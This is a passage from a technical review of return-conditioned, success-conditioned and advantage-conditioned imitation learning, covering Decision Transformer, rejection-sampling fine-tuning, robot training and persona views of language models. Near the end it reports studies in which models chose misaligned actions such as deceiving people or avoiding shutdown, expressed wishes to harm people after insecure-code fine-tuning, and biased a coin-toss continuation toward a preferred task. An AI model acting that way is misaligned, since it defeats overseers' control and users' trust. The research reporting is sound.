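A policy can sometimes achieve a higher return than any in its training data when asked for one, as Decision Transformer did on the Atari game Seaquest. In the task with 20 choices, a network might learn that higher requests go with more right answers and extrapolate correctly to 20, but the records alone can't confirm that it has done so.

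A sensible request can also become impossible partway through. If someone requests a 20-minute trip and spends the first 15 minutes in traffic, the remaining request is for five minutes, even if no one has ever finished from there in under ten. The model then receives a combination of state and request that was not in its training data, so it helps to log the remaining request during runs and compare it with the recorded returns from similar states.

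Kumar, Peng and Levine chose which return to request by fitting a bell curve near the top of the returns seen so far, and evaluated the policy at one standard deviation above the curve's mean. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return for their RvS policies and reported the best result. Such a search requires running the policy in the environment, which someone with only the records can't do. In that case, a return that a fair number of trajectories reached is a safer request than the maximum. When luck affects the return, even the highest common return may be a bad request, as the payoff of 3 was in the 100 records.

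### Comparisons with filtering and value-based learning

The simplest alternative to return conditioning is filtered cloning, which keeps the trajectories with the highest returns and clones them. It gives only one policy, but people who use return conditioning often want only the best policy.

Chen and colleagues compared cloning the top 10% of the data with Decision Transformer. On eight sets of recordings from simulated robots, cloning the top 10% scored 56.7 on average and Decision Transformer scored 56.1. On Atari, they used only 1% of the available data, so filtering left too little to learn from. On Breakout, cloning the top 10% scored 28.5, while Decision Transformer, which could also learn from the weaker games, scored 267.5.

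Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared Decision Transformer with plain cloning and CQL in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They favoured Decision Transformer for low-quality data with sparse rewards, where the reward comes only at the end. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated that part of the study in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and added filtered cloning. They used nine sets of recordings from simulated runners, with all rewards moved to the last step, and two robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

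| | Plain cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runners, average score | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Robot arm, success rate (%) | 45 | 30 | 86 | 89 |

Filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine sets of runner recordings, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. The differences in the averages are small compared with the variation between training runs, so it is safer to call the two methods equal. Even that is a poor result for Decision Transformer, which is more complicated. Omori and colleagues argue plausibly that this is because, when a trajectory either succeeds or fails, the return label only marks which trajectories are good, and filtering uses the same information.

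CQL's low scores are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues also moved the rewards to the last step, and CQL then scored 2.0 on one set of recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper. On recordings of the same kind, Omori and colleagues obtained 83.1 with CQL, higher than Decision Transformer's 71.6. Much of the apparent failure of value-based learning with late rewards may therefore come from the implementation or its settings.

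When rewards arrive throughout the task, value-based methods usually do better than return conditioning. Omori and colleagues report that CQL beat Decision Transformer on the original runner recordings in the earlier study, though not on the robot-arm tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did better on most of their benchmark data, especially the mazes. Return conditioning did well on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, where simple value-based learning was unstable. Value-based learning recovered when given 5,000 demonstrations from a trained policy.

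The instability arises because a value-based method selects the action with the highest estimated value, which may be one it has overestimated because nobody tried it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, describes the usual protections. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, while other methods avoid evaluating such actions. The survey also notes that neither these techniques nor return conditioning creates evidence for outcomes absent from the records.

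Recent work increasingly combines the two approaches. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, observe that many combined methods push the policy towards the highest-valued action whatever return is requested, so it can no longer produce different levels of performance. During training, their method, Q-Align DT, slightly changes the requested return and penalises the model if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty depends only on the order of the values, so errors in their size matter less. Yang and Zhang report competitive performance and much closer agreement between requested and achieved returns. They could also make a simulated robot run at different speeds by changing only the requested return.

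Filtered cloning is now the natural starting point for learning a single good policy when there are plenty of complete, successful trajectories. Return conditioning is worth the extra effort when one model must produce several levels of performance, or when there are too few good trajectories to train on those alone. A value estimate is usually necessary if good behaviour appears only in parts of different trajectories, or if returns depend heavily on luck. Records with only success labels, or with advantages instead of returns, allow other forms of filtering and conditioning.

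### Requested against achieved return

The main check on a return-conditioned policy is a plot of the return it achieves against the return requested. Prediction loss can't replace this plot. Emmons and colleagues found that loss on held-out records was only loosely related to performance, and a model that ignores the requested return may still predict most actions well.

The plot needs about ten requests across the range of recorded returns and a few above it. The policy should run at least 30 times for each request, and the plot should show the average return with its uncertainty. It should also include a diagonal line, where the achieved return equals the request, and a histogram of the recorded returns, as Paster and colleagues do, to show which requests have many examples. A horizontal line at the score of filtered cloning is also useful.

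| What the plot shows | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The points follow the diagonal within the recorded range | The model uses the request, and outcomes followed mostly from actions | Request the level you need |
| The points form a flat line | The model ignores the request, or the recorded returns hardly vary | Strengthen the request's effect on the network, or use filtered cloning |
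| The points rise but stay well below the diagonal | Luck produced many of the higher returns | Label with average returns, or estimate values |
| The points rise, then fall | High requests favour gambles or lie outside the data | Request the return at the peak |

Published results differ on how closely existing models achieve the return they are asked for. Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task they tried, and an almost perfect match on Pong and on two of the running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. Yang and Zhang ran several later versions of Decision Transformer 30 times per request and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, changing the request had almost no effect. The recordings may account for part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues made their HalfCheetah plot with data from an agent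 that was still learning, so the returns varied widely. When the records come from one policy of steady quality, the return label helps a model much less in predicting actions.

Making the plot requires running the policy, which can be dangerous if missing a target causes a collision. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied policies that are given both a requested reward and a requested total safety cost, such as the number of unsafe steps, in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On some tasks the policy exceeded the requested cost, on others it was far more cautious than necessary, and on one it did both, depending on the request.

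They proved that, in a nearly deterministic world with enough recorded trajectories at the requested levels, the gap between request and result is mainly a smooth random curve that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Because the curve is smooth, a test at one request helps predict the results of nearby requests. Their method therefore tries a new request only when earlier runs imply that it is very likely to stay within the safety limit.

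## Imitating only what worked

Filtered cloning did about as well as Decision Transformer, and the two methods are closely related. Cloning only successful trajectories, known as success conditioning, is return conditioning in which the outcome is either success or failure and the user always asks for success.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success after action $a$ in state $s$ if the behaviour policy continues from there, and let $V(s)$ be the average of that chance over the behaviour policy's own actions. With unlimited records, minimising log loss on the successful trajectories leads to

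$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_b(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right),$$

where $A = Q - V$ is the advantage. The first form is Bayes' rule, as before, with success as the outcome. The second gives the size of the change: an action whose chance of success is 20% above average becomes 20% likelier. Since $Q$ can't exceed 1, no action can become more than $1/V(s)$ times as likely.

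Deleting the thirty records with a return of zero from the 100 was the same filtering, with success defined as a return of at least 1. It did damage in that case because nobody knew about the deletion. Someone who filters on purpose can keep the failures on file and still find out how often each action fails.

### Training a language model on its own correct answers

Language-model developers often use success conditioning under the name of rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

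1. Sample several answers to each question from the current model.
2. Check every answer, for instance against a known solution.
3. Discard the answers that fail.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest with log loss.
5. Repeat with the new model, if more improvement is needed.

Here the expert is the behaviour policy, which is the model itself before the update. Russo gives several examples, including STaR, which trains a model on its own explanations when they led to the right answer, and one training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

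Suppose a model tackles a problem with algebra 30% of the time and by trying numbers the other 70%. Algebra gives the right answer in 60% of attempts, and trying numbers in 10%. So 18% of all its answers are correct and use algebra, and 7% are correct and come from trying numbers. After fine-tuning on the correct answers, the model uses algebra 18/25 = 72% of the time. If nothing else changes, its success rate rises from 25% to 46%. The lucky guesses stay in the training set, so it still tries numbers 28% of the time.

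A problem the model never solves contributes no training examples, and one it solves 80% of the time contributes eight times as many as one it solves 10% of the time. In the exact theory this imbalance is harmless, because each problem is a separate state with its own action probabilities. A real model shares its parameters among all the problems, so it will probably fit the easy ones best. Keeping the same number of correct answers for each problem reduces the imbalance.

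Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect training. If the fine-tuned model's log loss on successful responses exceeds the lowest possible value by $\Delta$ per response, its success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the exact conditioned policy's. This holds when transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model writes without outside input. For $\Delta = 0.02$, the bound is 10 percentage points. In a 500-token response, this $\Delta$ is an average excess of only 0.00004 per token, so the guarantee requires a very close fit.

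There is an exact link with ordinary reinforcement learning too. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises its success rate $\rho$ fastest. For a trajectory $\tau$ whose reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(\tau) \,\big|\, \text{success}\big] = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \ln \pi(\tau)\big] = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla\rho.$$

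The left-hand side is the direction of a training step on the successful answers, so a single step on fresh samples is a REINFORCE step with a different length. Many steps on the same batch instead move the model towards the policy that generated the batch, conditioned on success. The samples remain valid for this purpose even as the model changes.

### How much one round improves the policy

Many reinforcement learning methods maximise an estimate of the improvement while limiting how far the new policy may move from the current one, because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. The permitted area is called a trust region. Russo proved that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem without explicitly performing this kind of optimisation.

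The quantity it maximises is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The limit applies to the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},$$

averaged over the states in successful trajectories. The size of the limit comes from the records, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

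$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

It measures how much the chance of success depends on which action the behaviour policy draws. It is zero if every action is equally good, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

For the conditioned policy $\pi_+$, three quantities are equal in every state: the relative advantage (the average advantage of the policy's actions, divided by $V$), the chi-squared divergence from $\pi_b$, and the action-influence $I$. The formula for $\pi_+$ gives $\pi_+/\pi_b - 1 = A/V$, and substituting this into the chi-squared divergence gives $I$. The average advantage under $\pi_+$ is the average under $\pi_b$, which is zero, plus $\sum_a \pi_b A^2/V$. Dividing this average by $V$ also gives $I$.

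We can use the 100 records as a check. If success means a return of at least 1, the expert's success rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.700.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Chance of success | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| Probability after conditioning | 0.857 | 0.143 |

The new policy succeeds with probability 0.857 × 1 + 0.143 × 0.25 = 0.893. Each action's probability has moved by 9/35, so the three quantities are

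- relative advantage: (0.893 − 0.700) / 0.700 ≈ 0.276
- policy change: (9/35)² / 0.6 + (9/35)² / 0.4 ≈ 0.276
- action-influence: 0.6 × (0.30/0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.45/0.70)² ≈ 0.276

In a one-step task, the relative advantage equals the relative gain in success. In a longer task, the relative gain from any state is at least as large as the relative advantage there, because the policy also makes better choices later.

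The chi-squared divergence divides by the old probability, so it rises little when the new policy drops an action and a lot when it promotes a rare one. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in 10,000 times. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets that action's probability rise to about 1%. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old would let it rise to about 16%. Success conditioning therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour.

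### When the choice hardly matters

This caution can leave almost no improvement. In Russo's example, one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. The conditioned policy chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so it succeeds with probability

$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005.$$

Always taking the better action would give 0.505, so conditioning has achieved 1% of the possible improvement. The action-influence is 0.0001. Comparing the two averages would take about 20,000 trials of each action before the difference reached two standard errors, but it would then identify the better action. Conditioning shifts the policy toward that action by half a percentage point, however many trials there are.

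This kind of failure is easy to detect before running the new policy. Russo suggests taking successful trajectories held out from training and computing the chi-squared change at each step from the old and new models' full action probabilities. These changes are summed along each trajectory, and the sums are then averaged. The average estimates the relative improvement, to a first approximation, without new runs or labels.

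But the equality holds only for the exact conditioned policy. A model that has overfitted a few hundred correct answers will also have changed a lot. A tiny change is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning achieved little, but after a large change the success rate still needs to be tested. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

### Luck and changed objectives

Asking for a return of 3 made the policy worse with the 100 records, and asking for a return of 1 did the same in Paster and colleagues' gambling task. Yet Russo's theorem implies that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment.

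To see why, suppose the policy changes only its first action and then behaves as before. Conditioning moves probability from actions with a below-average chance of success to actions with an above-average one, so this change can't lower the policy's chance of success. The same is true of then changing the second action, and the third, until the whole policy has changed. Some poor actions end up in successful trajectories by luck, but they make up a smaller share of the actions there than in the behaviour policy's full record. Because the conditioned policy can't reproduce that luck, it doesn't always succeed, even though it learned only from successes. In the example it succeeds 89.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the behaviour policy.

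The guarantee applies only to the event used to define success. If the goal is a high average return, keeping only the trajectories whose return is above a threshold changes the objective, and the policy can pass the threshold more often while its average return falls.

Russo describes a labelling method that preserves the average. It rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the 100 records, this means dividing by 3, so a payoff of 3 always counts as a success, a payoff of 1 counts one time in three, and a payoff of 0 never counts. On average, this gives 20 safe successes and 10 risky ones.

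| What counts as success | Probability of playing safe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditioning) | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Random label with probability payoff/3 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 0.857 | 0.964 |
| Payoff of 3 | 0 | 0.750 |

Only the random labels come with a guarantee about the average payoff, but the threshold of 1 did better. Russo's formula for the gain from a substitute objective accounts for both thresholds. It multiplies the gain from the random labels by

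$$\sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{substitute}}}{I_{\text{true}}}} \times \text{correlation between the two sets of advantages}.$$

For a payoff of at least 1, the square root is 3.86 and the correlation is +1, so the gain grows from 0.0167 to 0.064. For a payoff of 3, the square root is 9 but the correlation is −1, so the gain becomes a loss of 0.15. A threshold can greatly amplify the effect of the actions, and the correlation determines whether this helps. With two actions, the correlation must be +1 or −1 unless the actions are equally good, but with more actions it can also lie anywhere in between.

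The random labels also depend on where zero sits on the payoff scale. Adding 9 to every payoff wouldn't change which action is better, but it would cut the first round's gain from 0.0167 to 0.0015, because both actions would then be labelled successes at nearly the same rate. Subtracting the lowest possible return before rescaling helps.

### Repeating the process

Each round can start from the previous round's policy, as long as that policy collects new trajectories. Filtering the same records twice changes nothing, because every record kept the first time is already a success. Russo did not establish where repeating the process leads. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of tasks, it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

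For a one-step choice, the policy after $k$ rounds has a simple form:

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_b(a)\,Q(a)^k.$$

In the 100 records, the probability of playing safe is 86% after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three. With success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the policy takes 110 rounds to reach a 90% probability of choosing the better action.

For longer tasks with discounting, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Their bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, where $p$ depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the end of a task, needs a number of rounds proportional only to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Brun and Sun's bound is for the worst case, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds. They also see the slowness as an advantage, since gradual changes keep learning stable.

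The restriction to actions that the starting policy takes is more serious. If the starting policy never succeeds from some state, there is nothing to imitate there. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so it could in theory reach almost any answer, but nobody will sample a proof with a probability of one in a trillion. The theorem also assumes exact success rates. With real samples, an action that the policy takes with probability 1 in 1,000 is absent from 37% of batches of 1,000, and training on such a batch makes the action even rarer.

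### Conditioning on advantage

A success label covers a whole trajectory. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up and finishes the job, cloning the successful trajectory teaches the drop along with the recovery. Advantage conditioning instead labels each action by whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. The policy is trained on all the actions with their labels, then given the above-threshold label when it has to act.

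In the 100 records, the safe action has an advantage of +0.10 in payoff and the risky one −0.15. With a threshold of zero, all safe choices are labelled positive and all gambles negative, so a policy asked for positive actions always plays safe and earns 1.00. This result requires an accurate average payoff for each action. If we instead estimate each record's advantage as its own payoff minus 0.90, the ten lucky gambles are also labelled positive. The policy then plays safe only six times in seven, as it did with a threshold of 1 on the return. Advantage labels are therefore better than return labels only to the extent that the advantage estimate averages out luck.

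Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two arms at 50 steps a second. Once the model has been pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and trained on the task with ordinary SFT, the training method, RECAP, works as follows.

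1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second, smaller model learns a value function from all the data so far. Each step has a reward of −1 and a failure has a large penalty, so the value of a promising state is roughly minus the number of steps left.
3. The program estimates each action's advantage by comparing the values now and 50 steps later.
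4. It sets a threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive.
5. The robot model trains on everything, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" placed before the actions. The program leaves the label out 30% of the time.
6. The robot tries again with the positive label, and the process repeats from step 1.

Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps (one second) later it predicts 900. The robot took 50 steps and reduced the predicted remaining steps by 100, so the advantage is +50. If the second prediction is 980, the advantage is −30. Luck during those 50 steps still affects the label, but the value function averages out whatever happens afterwards.

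The threshold controls how selective the policy is. For folding T-shirts and shorts, training on high-quality demonstrations produced a reliable but slow policy, so the team counted only about 10% of the data as positive. Leaving out some labels during training also teaches the model to act without one, so at run time the program can exaggerate the difference that the label makes. Strong exaggeration made the movements too aggressive, and the team relied mainly on the threshold.

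Actions a human operator takes during a correction always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. In each round, they retrain both models from their pretrained versions on all the data collected so far, because continuing from the previous round's models risked gradual drift.

### Results on real robots

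Amin and colleagues tested the robot on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. After the model learned from its own attempts, throughput more than doubled on espresso and on the harder laundry task, and the failure rate roughly halved. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the harder laundry task. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

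Some of the improvement needed no human corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised throughput by 50%. In another test, the team laid out a T-shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Box assembly used 600 unaided and 360 corrected attempts per round. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, so one disappointing round isn't necessarily a reason to stop.

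They also compared ways of using the value function on the T-shirt and shorts task, with the same robot data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses no labels and multiplies each action's log loss by the exponential of its advantage, so it learns mostly from the good actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, raises or lowers the probabilities of actions in small steps according to their advantages. Both fell far short of RECAP's throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO was stable only under a very tight limit on how much the policy could change, and then it improved little.

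This is good evidence that advantage conditioning suits a large model trained on stored data. It is weaker evidence against the alternatives, because the comparison covers only one task, PPO normally relies on fresh data after each small update, and AWR started from a version of the model pretrained without advantage conditioning.

### Is the value function measuring the right policy?

RECAP's value function learns from recorded returns, and the recordings mix human demonstrations, attempts by earlier versions of the robot's policy and attempts where an operator took over halfway. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALOE* that the value function therefore evaluates this mix of behaviour instead of the current policy. For example, if an operator always rescues the robot after a bad grasp, the recorded returns make a bad grasp look like a short delay, even if the robot could never recover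 alone. Amin and colleagues accept that RECAP's estimator is less optimal than the alternatives, but chose it because it was simple and reliable.

ALOE estimates the value of a sequence of actions from what the current policy would do next. It trains several such estimates and uses the lowest, to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the data. It then updates the policy with AWR-style weights. On phone assembly, ALOE succeeded more often than RECAP. In one comparison of the two methods' value functions, the one from RECAP sometimes gave a high advantage to closing the gripper on nothing.

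ALOE succeeded in 58.7% of attempts at folding laundry. This fell to 50.3% when the estimate ignored which action the robot took, and to 45.0% when it was also trained on recorded returns, as in RECAP. With 60 attempts per version, each figure has an uncertainty of more than six points, so the order is plausible but not certain. ALOE's results also suggest that weighting by advantage can work well with a better value function, so AWR's failure in the earlier comparison is harder to attribute to the weighting alone.

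### Does the label reach the actions?

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) dispute two other parts of the design. The first is converting a numerical estimate into a label. Subtracting two noisy predictions gives an even noisier difference, and a small error near the threshold changes the label. They instead train a classifier to predict the label directly from two camera frames. The classifier learns from ordinary demonstrations to recognise whether the second frame came at least 30 frames after the first. When it later compares frames 50 apart, it classifies normal progress as a long gap and a stall or a step backwards as a short one.

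The second is the text label, which must pass through the language part of the model before it affects the part that generates movements. ALIGN uses the label to adjust the signals in every layer of the movement network, much as Kumar, Peng and Levine did with requested returns.

For each of two tasks, the training data combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and tried again. The table gives the percentage of 30 attempts that succeeded.

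| | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the ordinary demonstrations | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning all the demonstrations | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Labels in the style of $\pi^*_{0.6}$, as text | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Direct labels, as text | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Direct labels, in every layer (ALIGN) | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The extra demonstrations barely changed the results of plain cloning, presumably because the clone copied the mistakes along with the recoveries. There is fairly good evidence that changing how the label enters the network helps, since successes over both tasks rose from 33 to 44 out of 60 with the same labels. The benefit of the new labels is less clear, because on the key task they were hardly more accurate than the old ones, and the rise from 26.7% to 40.0% is a difference of four attempts. ALIGN also learned only from demonstrations, so these results don't show how it would compare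 after several rounds of practice.

Comparisons with RECAP are also difficult because rival teams have had to rebuild it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that RECAP's official code was unavailable at submission, so the comparison used an open-source reproduction of the advantage-conditioned part. The paper concludes that neither method has been shown to be better overall, partly because RePO-VLA deliberately creates slips and other mishaps to learn from, while RECAP uses those that occur on their own.

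Wang and colleagues' test of the label is useful for models trained by any method. They keep the camera images and random noise fixed, change only the label, and check whether the predicted movements change consistently. If the movements don't, setting the label to positive can't improve anything. Even if they do, the robot still has to be run with each label, because a consistent change could make its performance worse.

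### Are human corrections always good?

RECAP treats every correction as positive, which has some practical appeal because a correction often shows a recovery the robot has never managed. An inaccurate value function could give low scores to the actions the robot most needs to learn. But Amin and colleagues note that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, that even experts do it unevenly, and that corrections don't teach subtler things such as speed.

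*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested how good human corrections are. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and their interventions produced about 40,000 recorded steps. Measured with a separately trained value function, the corrections were worse than full demonstrations by similar people and did not consistently bring the robot closer to success. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, not immediately after a bad action.

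The corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, though both approaches usually worked. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Labelling both as good can leave the policy switching between two incompatible plans. The corrections came from study participants using a simulator, so trained operators may well do better, but the results are a reason not to assume that corrections are good without checking.

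Q-OIL treats a person's correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of the person's actions, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. A separate value estimate without the bonus keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the intervention. Otherwise the robot would learn to get stuck, because getting stuck leads to help. On simulated and real robots, Q-OIL raised success by 10% to 50% over competing methods.

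*BEE* (2026) falls between these two. It relies on people's corrections being consistent in some respects and variable in others. When someone guides a plug into a socket, for instance, the final alignment may be nearly the same every time while the speed of approach varies. BEE learns to predict both the correction and its consistency along each dimension of movement, then keeps the policy close to the human's corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary.

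## When the records come from many different people

Driving logs, chess archives and web pages come from thousands of people who differ in skill, habits and aims. A clone trained on such records learns a mixture of their policies. If author $i$ acts according to the policy $\pi_i$, the lowest log loss belongs to

$$\pi(a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_i P(i \mid \text{history})\,\pi_i(a \mid \text{history}).$$

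The trajectories don't need labels saying who produced them. A model that receives the history learns how much weight to give each person's behaviour from log loss alone, because the actions so far are evidence about who is acting.

### Working out who is acting

Suppose two people each chose between safe and risky many times in a row. Ann plays safe 90% of the time and Ben 30%. With equal numbers of records from each, 60% of all choices are safe, as in the 100 records. A safe choice multiplies the odds that the person is Ann by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a risky one divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7.

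| Choices so far | Probability that it is Ann | Predicted chance that the next choice is safe |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 50% | 60% |
| Safe | 75% | 75% |
| Safe, safe | 90% | 84% |
| Safe, safe, risky | 56% | 64% |
| Risky | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Risky, risky | 2% | 31% |

An imitator that can't see the history gives the safe choice a 60% probability every time, so it behaves like neither person. Its overall frequency of safe choices is right, and the error shows up only across several choices. It plays safe exactly six times in a quarter of its ten-choice runs. Only about 2% of the recorded runs have exactly six safe choices, because Ann's runs cluster around nine and Ben's around three.

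If an imitator's input includes the history of what it has done so far, then after a few choices it will keep acting like one type of person in the records. Here that correctly reproduces the mixture of people in the data, but a model can also wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about facts missing from its input.

### The prompt as evidence about the author

For a language model, the prompt serves the same purpose as those first few choices. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents, each a list of statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on the documents without labelling who wrote them. A simple classifier could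 identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Setting the internal state to its average for the first type of author made the network write that type's statements 89% of the time.

Real documents are similar. Someone who writes "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is" probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a good prediction of the next sentence takes them into account. Andreas also describes tests of early large language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither prompt contained any information about the questions. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from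 predicting the wrong sort of author rather than from a lack of information in the model. It is harder to explain the 42% of answers that were still wrong with the professor prompt as predictions of the wrong author.

### Authors or the wider world?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a model needs to predict more than individual authors. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model can't predict a reporter's next sentence without some idea of the event being reported. They compare the training data to the output of a camera pointed at the world. The camera includes everything between an event and the training set, such as the crawler that finds pages and the filter that removes some of them. In this report's terms, the model has to predict the whole data-generating process.

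A language model's prompt can specify only what the records would show. A newspaper's name at the top of a page makes it more likely that the newspaper published it, but parodies and forgeries carry the name too. Similarly, asking for a correct proof yields the kind of text that follows such requests in the records, which may not be a correct proof.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model would represent the writer's immediate surroundings in most detail, since distant events rarely help predict the next word. The two views may therefore differ little in practice for much ordinary text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a version of the author view for chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to write many characters and later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant.

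Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning that changed models' behaviour more broadly than expected. Models trained to add security flaws to code without being asked also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader effect disappeared when the training prompts included requests for insecure code. The mixture formula provides a possible explanation. A malicious programmer is much more likely than an honest one to add flaws unasked, but either might add them on request.

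Other results fit the wider view better. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had seen no demonstrations of this, so it could not have learned it only by copying how authors write.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similar effect in pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. In two of the versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of extra articles, stories and other documents about AIs behaving well or badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows what percentage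 of the time the models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions that the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The models seem to have used descriptions of AIs to predict what an AI would do, and given that prediction as their own answer. The effect persisted after further training. When both models had the same fine-tuning and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. These were choices between two written options, which are very different from behaviour over a long task.

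Neither view fully explains a model that has had a lot of further training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a task the model prefers if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, while the version before further training usually gave each side about 50%. Pure prediction doesn't account for this bias, because a coin toss doesn't depend on which task the assistant prefers.

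If fine-tuning only changed the weights in the mixture, it could choose among existing authors but not create a new one. In the online discussion *the persona selection model*, one commenter predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will instead distort the existing character. The mixture describes a pretrained model well and is a useful first guess about a chatbot, but it needs testing in the chatbot's case.

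### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

A model that exactly copies the combined behaviour of many people can't do better than the best of them if they all face the same situations equally often. As Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence*, its average reward is the average of theirs. But we don't have to choose actions with exactly the probabilities the model learned.

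Suppose two people solve separate chess puzzles, half of them openings and half endgames, with ten possible moves in each. One always finds the best opening move but picks at random in endgames, and the other does the reverse. Each finds the best move 55% of the time. A clone trained on both people's moves gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 in every puzzle, so it also scores 55% if it samples from its predicted probabilities. Each of the nine other moves has a probability of only 0.05, so the clone would solve every puzzle if it always chose the most likely move.

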